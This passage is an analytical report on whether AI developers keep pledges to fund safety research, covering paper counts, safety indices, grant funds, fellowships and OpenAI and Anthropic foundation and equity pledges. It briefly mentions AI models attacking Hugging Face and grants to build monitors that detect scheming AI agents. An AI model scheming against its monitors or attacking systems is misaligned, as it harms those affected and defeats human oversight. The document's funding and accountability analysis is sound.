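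The Future of Life Institute made the most recent count for its July 2026 index. It extended a list that Zach Stein-Perlman had maintained until July 2025, bringing it up to the end of May 2026. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It leaves out capabilities research, papers on hallucinations, and model cards (the documents that describe a new model).

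| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the three largest publishers, this works out at 28 papers a year in 2023 and 2024, close to the 31 a year that Delaney and colleagues found for a slightly earlier period. The ranking is less certain than the overall pace, because Google DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic until the end of 2024 and Anthropic's lead comes entirely from 2025. New compilers took over the list halfway through that year, and some of the jump may come from a change in how they searched.

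### Why papers are a poor measure of resources

A single paper can change these citation totals a great deal. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research from 17,709 citations by nearly three-quarters.

Companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons: a safety technique may help competitors build better products, details of a defence may help attackers get round it, and writing a paper takes time. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If so, a fall in its output is not evidence that its safety research has lost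 staff or compute.

Secrecy probably affects capabilities research more than safety research, which makes safety's share of a company's papers an especially misleading measure of its share of the company's research. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Those figures don't show that companies give safety a larger share of their effort than universities do. If a company ran 100 research projects, 6 of them on safety, and published half of its safety projects but only a tenth of the others, it would publish about 3 safety papers and 9 others. Safety would then make up roughly a quarter of its papers but only 6 percent of its projects.

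Developers have good reasons to publish safety work in particular. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had sped up its sharing of safety work in progress, including on a blog it launched in December 2025. A count of its blog posts would therefore rise even if it were doing no more research than before.

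The counts also differ in what they include as safety research and which company they credit for it. Strauss and colleagues include research on bias, which the Future of Life Institute would mostly exclude because it focuses on extreme risks. They also combine Google and DeepMind throughout, whereas Delaney and colleagues leave out Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. Strauss and colleagues could therefore credit Google DeepMind with a 2022 Google Brain paper on making models safer that Delaney and colleagues would not count.

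The biggest problem with using paper counts to judge a compute pledge is that papers require very different amounts of compute. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models. Research on overseeing very capable models may need several large training runs. If one company publishes 20 papers on small models that each took 1,000 GPU-hours, and another publishes a single paper that took a million, the second company has used 50 times as much compute. The Superalignment team's December 2023 paper on weaker models controlling stronger ones counts as one paper, whatever share of the promised compute it used.

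### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety research only as part of a category it calls existential safety. The category has four indicators: the number of safety papers a company has published, its strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers from a panel of seven weighted the evidence on all four as they saw fit and gave each company a letter grade, and the institute averaged the grades.

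Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six companies failed. According to the institute, the top three did better only because they had stronger records of research and of support for outside researchers. Anthropic got the same grade as OpenAI even though its list of papers is more than 50% longer.

The institute also surveyed all nine companies, asking for the number of technical staff on each safety team, with each person counted once. Five companies replied, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported ten or more people in a centre that works on the safety of current products, for example by preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

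The one company that disclosed a headcount has no papers in the institute's count. The two facts are consistent, because people who build misuse filters for a chatbot seldom write about extreme risks. The larger developers have less excuse for not disclosing their headcounts, since competitors can already estimate the size of a safety team from job titles and author lists.

The index doesn't measure how much a company spends internally on safety. The institute acknowledges it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. Its grades are therefore more useful for comparing what companies have made public than for checking whether a company kept a promise about resources.

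### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the month OpenAI made its compute pledge, it and six other companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Nine more companies signed later. One commitment was "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and advance AI safety research. It set no amount of staff, money or compute, so a very small effort could satisfy the wording.

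Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored all 16 companies. They used only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every criterion. They agreed in about three-quarters of cases, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

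Twelve of the 16 companies met the criterion for advancing safety research. Anthropic met it by describing its research directions, and Amazon by developing and sharing tools for safeguards and safety tests. Adobe did not, because Wang and colleagues didn't count its research on fairness as safety research. The criterion is scored yes or no, so a company that publishes one qualifying project gets the same mark as one with hundreds of safety researchers.

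The criterion on trust and safety teams comes closer to measuring resources. To meet it, a company had to identify such a team and provide documents indicating that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, met it, both through evidence of authority. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their preparations for launching models and had empowered their teams to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic failed this criterion despite having the two highest overall scores, 83 and 80 percent respectively. Anthropic had described speeding up safety work as a company goal, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had empowered a trust and safety team.

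A company scored zero whenever the researchers found too little public evidence, so these failures don't show that the teams lacked resources. A well-funded team that its employer never described would fail too. Wang and colleagues call the wording of this commitment exceptionally broad, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct suggested it wasn't keeping the commitment. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, and that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments. Such reports would be especially useful for resource pledges.

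Companies' scores on such measures also depend on how much they choose to disclose, so a developer that stops describing its safety teams could lose points without cutting any jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### Whether these measures match the staff and compute evidence

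Publications help distinguish developers that do some research on extreme risks from those that appear to do almost none. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI have no qualifying papers in nearly three and a half years. Because companies benefit from publishing safety research, such a long gap is fairly good evidence that they have little to publish. The institute also found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

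The differences among the leaders are less clear. Anthropic has more papers than OpenAI, which fits the other evidence, since Anthropic has kept its named safety groups while OpenAI has closed several teams and lost much of its senior safety staff. Google DeepMind is hard to assess because it has published no well-known figure for its safety staff or compute. Its 40 papers are therefore some of the best public evidence that it has put substantial resources into safety research, but they don't show whether those resources are growing or shrinking.

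The evidence conflicts most clearly for OpenAI in 2024. The company disbanded its Superalignment team that year, and insiders said the team had received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. By August, roughly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left. Yet OpenAI had 12 safety papers in 2024, six times as many as in 2023 and more than in any other full year of the institute's count. It also came first in Wang and colleagues' scoring, which covered documents released up to that December. Someone who saw only the papers and the scorecard could easily conclude that OpenAI took its compute pledge most seriously in 2024.

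Publication delay may be part of the explanation, since papers often appear months after the research and some of the 12 may report work by people who had already left. OpenAI's total fell to 9 in 2025, but it published 5 papers in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 12 a year, so delay is unlikely to explain everything. Other teams at OpenAI may have written many of the papers. That would partly support the company's claim that safety work was happening outside the Superalignment team, but not its claim that the 2023 pledge had always covered such work. Outsiders could test both explanations by comparing the papers' author lists with the team's membership and departure dates. They still couldn't work out how much of the promised compute the research had used unless the authors had reported their GPU-hours.

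## Grant records of developer-funded outside research

Researchers seldom report how many GPU-hours a paper took, but they usually name their funders. Papers' acknowledgments and the recipient lists that funds publish therefore provide a record of a developer's grants to outsiders, but not of its internal spending.

Developers support outside safety research in four main ways. Some make cash grants themselves. Some put cash into a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. Others run fellowships, which pay individuals for a fixed period and usually provide mentors from the company. Developers also give researchers free use of models or computing power, mostly as credits for a service the company sells.

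| Programme | Announced | Sum | Funders | Known awards | All awarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | Two rounds; 11 grants worth over $5 million in the second | No, as of August 2026 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | No full list | Unknown |
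| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million, up from £15 million at launch | UK AI Security Institute and 15 partners, including OpenAI (£5.6 million) | At least 60 projects | Yes |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | April 2026 | Not stated | OpenAI | Unknown | Runs until February 2027 |
| Multi-agent safety call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others | Due in autumn 2026 | Unknown |
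| Thinking Machines safety grants | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown |
| Child-safety research network | November 2026 | $2 million | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

### Pooled funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) described it as a new $10 million fund. In the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies called the money "initial funding" and presented the fund as an important part of keeping their White House commitment to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems.

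In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed the total as $10 million or more, so the fund seems to have received little after its initial funding. The Forum hasn't broken the total down by donor. Even if the four companies had supplied all $10 million and the philanthropic donors nothing, the companies would have averaged $2.5 million each.

In April 2024, the fund invited its first grantees to develop better tests of frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of those models. Grantees therefore could not look for dangers in a model that a company was still deciding whether to release.

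A wider call followed in late 2024, open to academic laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies, according to UCSC's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024), a university notice to researchers. A year later, in December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients and their projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, for example, was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund at first, had announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the change of manager may explain part of the delay.

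After nearly three years, the companies' fund had paid for two rounds of research and had not spent all its money. If it began with slightly more than 10 million dollars and spent slightly more than 5 million on the second round, the first round and the unspent remainder together come to about 5 million. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, now manages the fund and plans to use what is left for narrow projects on urgent problems.

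The Alignment Project has a better public record. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 to fund alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards in February 2026. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, funded 60 and published the full list.

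New donors added £12 million to the project, nearly half of it from OpenAI (£5.6 million). At an average of about £450,000 per funded project, OpenAI's money would pay for roughly 12 of the 60.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution to UK AISI's pooled fund as 7.5 million dollars. This is one of the easiest resource pledges to check because OpenAI named the amount and the recipient, and UK AISI independently reported the same amount and what the pooled money funded. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over 27 million pounds, the entire fund, though this doesn't confirm that the money was paid out. Anthropic and Microsoft also joined the coalition, but the institute's announcements don't include the amounts they gave. Amazon's cloud business offered up to 5 million pounds in computing credits on top of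 the cash, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that is also a partner.

In February, UK AISI said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. No developer broke a promise in this case. But when OpenAI made its grant, it argued that the field benefits from "sustained investment" in independent research, and researchers can't plan a career around a single round of funding.

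Google DeepMind's latest programme is too new to judge. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offered up to 10 million dollars, with four partners, for research on what happens when millions of AI agents built by different organisations interact. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* notice lists grants of up to 300,000 dollars and up to 1 million, so the full amount would fund 33 of the smaller grants or 10 of the larger ones at their maximum sizes. Google DeepMind expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Because the pledge was for "up to" 10 million, awarding less would not break it.

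### Fellowships and free access

OpenAI (2026) described its Safety Fellowship as a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, a little under five months, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) gives its length as six months. Fellows get a stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI's researchers.

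OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after the *New Yorker* published Farrow and Marantz's investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). A fellowship takes longer than that to design, so the article's publication can hardly have prompted it. But OpenAI had answered the reporters' questions and knew the story was coming, so it may have chosen the announcement date with the story in mind.

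OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a budget for the new programme. Its earlier student fellowship, part of the Fast Grants, was worth 150,000 dollars a year. At that rate, each place in the new programme would cost about 59,000 dollars, and a cohort of 30 would cost less than 2 million dollars.

Anthropic runs a comparable scheme, the Anthropic Fellows programme, which pays outside researchers to work on safety with mentors from the company. A fellowship also lets a company try out possible recruits, so part of the cost is a hiring expense, although this doesn't make the research less useful.

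Free access to models is harder to value than a stipend. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to 50,000 dollars in credits for the company's Tinker service to people studying the safety of models whose weights anyone can download. If half of Tinker's price were profit, a full grant would cost the company 25,000 dollars, or even less if the chips would otherwise be idle.

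Whether a study happens can still depend on a small amount of access. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges funding from the Flemish government, the European Union and the US National Science Foundation, as well as model credits from OpenAI "that enabled our experiments". Public money seems to have paid for most of the researchers' time, while OpenAI supplied the model they studied. A record of cash grants alone would omit OpenAI's contribution.

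### The Fast Grants, from announcement to results

In December 2023, five months after its compute pledge, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a 10 million dollar grant program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between 100,000 and 2 million dollars. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

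The research topics followed the Superalignment team's agenda. They included interpretability, ways of using AI to help people evaluate other AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject of the team's December 2023 paper on weaker models controlling stronger ones. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

In its answers to applicants, OpenAI asked grantees only to send a brief email each quarter and to make their results public at the end. It planned to invite them to a Slack workspace shared with its researchers and to hold office hours. It also hoped to pay the students' compute money to them directly, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Direct payment would bypass the university grant offices that would otherwise have kept a record.

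OpenAI's share of the 10 million dollars is uncertain, and its announcement doesn't give the split. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI publicised and administered the programme. If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed at most 5 million dollars.

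Five months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike and Sutskever, two of the 18 people the announcement credited, left the company that month, and a third, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July. Grantees may have received all their money but lost much of the mentoring, since office hours and a research community are much harder to keep up than payments after the people who awarded the grants have gone. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond its first year if it went well, but doesn't appear to have run a second round.

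Some of the grants reached researchers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), published two months after the team closed, lists "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" among one author's sources of support. This is good evidence that the grant was awarded, but it shows very little about what the grant achieved. The same author also had support from Stanford Data Science, and may have listed every current source of income, as academics normally do. The co-authors acknowledged nine other funders, including Google, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. The paper's subject, technical work that could help people govern AI, was not among the topics OpenAI had singled out.

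An outsider could build a partial list of grantees by searching for more such acknowledgments. The list would omit anyone who published nothing, and it wouldn't give amounts, because authors almost never state how much they received. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full list of recipients or the total it paid, though it could easily do so, since it chose the grantees and asked each of them for quarterly updates. Until it does, outsiders can conclude that OpenAI kept at least some of this pledge, but they can't tell whether it kept all of it.

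### How large the sums are

Adding up the headline sums also overstates the developers' contribution, because those sums include philanthropic and government money. Eric Schmidt or his organisations contributed to four of the programmes in the table (the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and Google DeepMind's call). Schmidt Sciences, which he founded with Wendy Schmidt in 2024, has also awarded more than 10 million dollars to 27 projects through its own safety programme.

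Even by a generous estimate, OpenAI's funding for outside research is small beside what it promised to spend internally. If it had paid for all of the Fast Grants and, implausibly, the whole AI Safety Fund, its total would be about $30 million over three years, including $7.5 million for the Alignment Project and $2 million for child-safety research but excluding fellowships and credits. That is at most about 3 percent of the potential value of the compute OpenAI pledged in 2023, which Farrow and Marantz put at more than $1 billion in April 2026.

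The comparison uses what OpenAI promised the Superalignment team, and insiders say the team got only a small part of that. But even $100 million would be more than three times the generous estimate. The percentage would be lower still if the denominator were OpenAI's total research spending, which would be larger.

For an individual researcher, the gap is mostly in compute. A Fast Grants student had 75,000 dollars a year for compute and other research costs. At 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy 30,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running between three and four chips all year. That is enough for many experiments on small models but far too little to train a frontier model.

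Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, runs on a 36 million dollar grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That one grant is about as large as the entire Alignment Project, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution.

### Independence and dependence

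OpenAI made a good case for paying outside researchers when it joined the Alignment Project. It conceded that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and saw its own strength in research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. But today's dominant methods might stop working as AI advances, and the field would then need ideas from people who had never relied on them. A company's own teams are badly placed to supply those ideas because they share the same models, managers and roadmap.

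Grants can also bring in people who would probably never join a developer. The Alignment Project is funding the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI, and a Stanford group led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli that wants to make the results of training more predictable. There seems to be no shortage of such people. UK AISI turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted. Funding those at the average grant size would have cost about 18 million pounds more. Some were presumably weak, but a developer wanting to give more would have had plenty to choose from.

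Researchers may avoid offending whoever pays them. This risk depends heavily on who picks the projects. OpenAI chose both the topics and the winners for the Fast Grants, but it had no say in either for the Alignment Project and said its money would not influence the existing selection process.

That arrangement is much better, though the field is too small for complete separation. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the British government department that includes UK AISI, lists a Google DeepMind scientist on the project's advisory board, along with Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero received one of the grants. The board guides strategy, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so Bengio's membership doesn't imply he had any part in that award.

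Funders can also protect researchers' independence in the grant terms. On 12 November 2026 OpenAI committed 2 million dollars to an international network studying how AI affects children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive findings. This research wouldn't count towards a pledge on aligning superintelligence, but the same terms would suit alignment grants well.

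No such clause protects a researcher from losing the next grant. A group that depends on one developer's money has to consider whether its grant will be renewed whenever it finds something embarrassing, even if the developer has never complained. It therefore matters that Redwood had a large philanthropic grant when it investigated OpenAI. Philanthropy isn't fully independent of the industry either. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of safety funding would come only after two AI companies listed their shares. Gifts from the OpenAI Foundation or from Anthropic's founders and staff would depend on those companies' valuations.

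A company can withdraw access to its models more easily than cash it has already granted. A university can keep paying a student from a grant it has received, but credits are useful only while the company runs the service and lets the researcher use it. If the company retires the model, other scientists can't repeat the experiments. Thinking Machines Lab's grants carry less of this risk because they support work on downloadable models. Grantees still have the weights after their credits run out, and others can download them to check the results, but both need chips to run them.

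## What corporate filings show about foundation and equity pledges

AI developers and their founders have made their largest pledges for the public good in shares. These pledges are worth more than $200 billion at November 2026 prices, while OpenAI's own money for outside research since 2023 totals about $30 million on a generous estimate.

A foundation that owns 1 percent of a $100 billion company has $1 billion on paper, but it can't pay salaries with shares. It could pay them from dividends, the part of its profits that a company pays out to shareholders, but fast-growing companies usually keep that money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's share prospectus, has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends". Without dividends, the foundation has to sell shares or borrow against them.

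To sell its shares, the foundation has to find buyers, and selling a very large stake may push the price down. It can borrow against the shares instead, but the lender takes them as security. If the foundation borrows $300 million and its stake then falls in value from $1 billion to $400 million, the lender will probably want some of its money back. Either way, the foundation can't know today how many researchers it will be able to pay in five years.

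### The OpenAI Foundation's commitment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up its for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation still controlled the business and held shares in it worth about $130 billion. The Foundation will get more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, which he didn't specify. Microsoft held 27 percent after the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

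Taylor also announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment, a little under a fifth of what its shares were then worth. The money is for health, including open medical datasets and funding for scientists, and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience. Taylor compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect hospitals, banks and power grids from online attacks. He didn't say how much each area would get or when the Foundation would spend it.

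AI resilience is broader than safety research. Taylor described it as maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks, which would cover a grant to protect a hospital from AI-assisted hackers and presumably also research on aligning superintelligence. If half of the $25 billion went to resilience and a tenth of that went to alignment, alignment researchers would get $1.25 billion, about what Farrow and Marantz thought the 2023 compute pledge might be worth. But the Foundation could fulfil the whole commitment without funding any alignment research.

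### What the Foundation has granted so far

In March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would support life science and health research and help reduce AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. That pace might suit medical research, but it is very slow for a risk that OpenAI said in 2023 it wanted to solve in four years.

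The most detailed account of the grants, *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), is not very reliable. It is from a Chinese finance column, and the publisher labels it as AI-generated. It reports that the Foundation gave grants of about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, and that it approved $1 billion over eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions. The article seems to place those eight months before 2026, which can't be right if the Foundation gave only $41 million in 2025. They are more likely the first eight months of 2026, in which case the Foundation approved the $1 billion it had promised well ahead of its deadline.

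Almost none of the money the Foundation gave in 2025 can have gone to AI safety. According to 理财随手记, $40.5 million of it went to 208 American nonprofits for community work and for widening access to AI's opportunities, which left about $500,000 for everything else.

The record for 2026 is less complete. In October the Foundation announced $50 million in grants to 163 nonprofits. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes the recipients as community service providers, arts organisations and local news outlets. They can spend the money as they like. The same month, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Neither the grants nor the partnership funds safety research, and together they account for at most a tenth of the $1 billion.

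The rest could include a good deal of safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's website lists AI resilience as one of three priority programmes, but the Foundation doesn't appear to have published how much it has granted for resilience, or how much of that pays for research on aligning or overseeing AI. It could easily produce either figure, since it approved each grant and knows what the money was for.

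The Foundation's wealth has grown much faster than its giving. 理财随手记 puts the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, up $37 billion from the value Taylor gave two months earlier. If both figures are right, the increase was larger than the entire $25 billion commitment. A fixed sum protects grant recipients if the shares fall, but the Foundation has promised them none of the gains.

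### Tax filings, attorneys general and the Musk case

OpenAI's nonprofit must file a public tax return each year. Farrow and Marantz found that OpenAI had dropped safety from the main activities it describes there. The change is embarrassing for a charity whose founders worried about unsafe AI, but it is weak evidence about the resources it gives to safety research. Someone may have cut the word to shorten the description, and a charity can fund safety research without mentioning safety in its return.

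The grants listed on a charity's return are much better evidence, because the return shows who received each grant and how much it was. The return for 2026, the first year of large grants, isn't due until 2027. Outsiders will then be able to check the Foundation's billion-dollar pledge against a formal record, although money approved but not yet paid may still be hard to trace.

The Foundation's main legal obligation comes from charity law, which requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce this, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of California and Delaware before it could restructure. Taylor wrote that OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with their offices, but he didn't list them or mention a minimum for grants or safety spending.

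Such a minimum would be hard to enforce through the Foundation's purpose alone. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which is broad enough to cover both a cancer dataset and a local theatre's experiments with AI. An attorney general could act if directors enriched themselves, but would have little to object to if they gave the full $25 billion to medical research and nothing to alignment.

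Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money, sued to enforce its early promises. Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their gifts unless they attached conditions, so enforcement depends largely on the attorneys general. The promises in Musk's claim also predated the 2023 compute pledge and the $25 billion commitment. His case could therefore clarify what a charity owes its first donors, but it was a poor test of whether anyone could enforce the later promises.

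### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, its employees and its seven founders have all promised shares. The company's contribution is a 5 percent stake, announced on 18 October 2026 and subject to its stockholders' approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises 50 percent above a baseline, and the shares may not be used for lobbying or political giving.

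The prospectus that Anthropic filed eight days later gives the size of the fund, which Park had asked about. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a contribution of 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of its fully diluted shares at the end of June. A fully diluted count includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. The later sale of new shares has reduced the percentage. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, and the fund holds about 4.7 percent of those.

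Park's other questions are still unanswered. In late November, Canelakes found that the company had no timetable for giving the money away, though it had promised more detail on the fund's governance in the coming months.

Safety research is probably not the fund's main purpose. Anthropic wrote that it does safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggested that the fund make large donations to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and its main example was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's reasoning would also make the fund a good fit for safety research with no commercial value, which a company has little reason to pay for itself, but Anthropic didn't mention that possibility.

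Its recent cash commitments have a similar emphasis. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The money might help bring about laws that make AI safer, but it funds political campaigning rather than research.

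### Employees' pledges and the company's match

Anthropic also adds shares of its own when employees pledge some of theirs to charity. In 2022 its job listings offered a 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity. People who follow the scheme say that in 2025 Anthropic cut the offer for new staff to a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter of their equity, and let earlier employees keep the old terms. Canelakes reports that the plan documents filed with the prospectus show a 3-to-1 match for longer-serving staff and a 1-to-1 match for newer ones, which is consistent with this account.

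Together, the two changes cut the number of shares charities receive from the largest matched pledge by three quarters. Under the old terms, an employee with 1,000 shares who pledges as many as the company will match gives 500 and Anthropic adds 1,500, so charities get 2,000. Under the new terms, she gives 250 and Anthropic adds 250, so charities get 500. If a new employee with 1,000 shares gave half of them anyway, Anthropic would match only the first 250.

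Even so, most of the shares pledged so far seem to qualify for the generous 3-to-1 match. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from the company. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, which would require about two-thirds of the pledged shares to qualify for 3 to 1.

Growth in Anthropic's value has mattered far more than the terms of the match. When the company was worth about $60 billion, one writer in the forum thread *akrolsmir s shortform* roughly estimated that employees would give $90 million a year. The company's match would bring the total to $180 million at 1 to 1 or $360 million at 3 to 1. The offer price made Anthropic worth 25 times as much, so if the other assumptions stayed the same, the total with a 1-to-1 match would now be $4.5 billion a year. The writer also assumed that a fifth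 of employees would take part, but about half do.

These pledges cost the company's other owners, because the match gives away part of what they own. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense connected with its giving. A company wouldn't normally record a non-binding promise as an expense.

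The employees' money will arrive slowly. After a listing, existing shareholders usually can't sell until a waiting period, called a lockup, ends. For most of Anthropic's existing shareholders, the lockup lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring. Some will then use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants over time. Donors get the tax benefit as soon as they put shares into the account, but US law doesn't require it to pay out anything in a given year.

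It isn't clear how much of this will go to AI safety either. Pollard found charities preparing for gifts to fight extreme poverty and to study the welfare of wild animals. Many of Anthropic's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Its members have funded AI safety for years but have also funded global health and animal welfare, and they disagree about which cause should get additional money.

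### The founders' 80 percent

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they hold about 1.69 billion shares in total. At the offer price, 80 percent of those shares were worth $112 billion, which makes this pledge the largest of Anthropic's three promises.

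The founders' pledge also has the least legal force. In the prospectus, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and told investors they weren't legally binding. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also face the longest lockup, up to a year from 18 November 2026, although they may be able to sell some shares after about six months.

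In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei presented the pledge mainly as a response to inequality. According to Sataua, he argued that people whom AI makes rich have a responsibility to address its economic consequences, and he feared a concentration of wealth that would "break society". A founder could therefore keep the pledge in full by giving 80 percent of their fortune to unemployed workers, without funding any safety research. One early planned gift is also unrelated to safety research. Pollard reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

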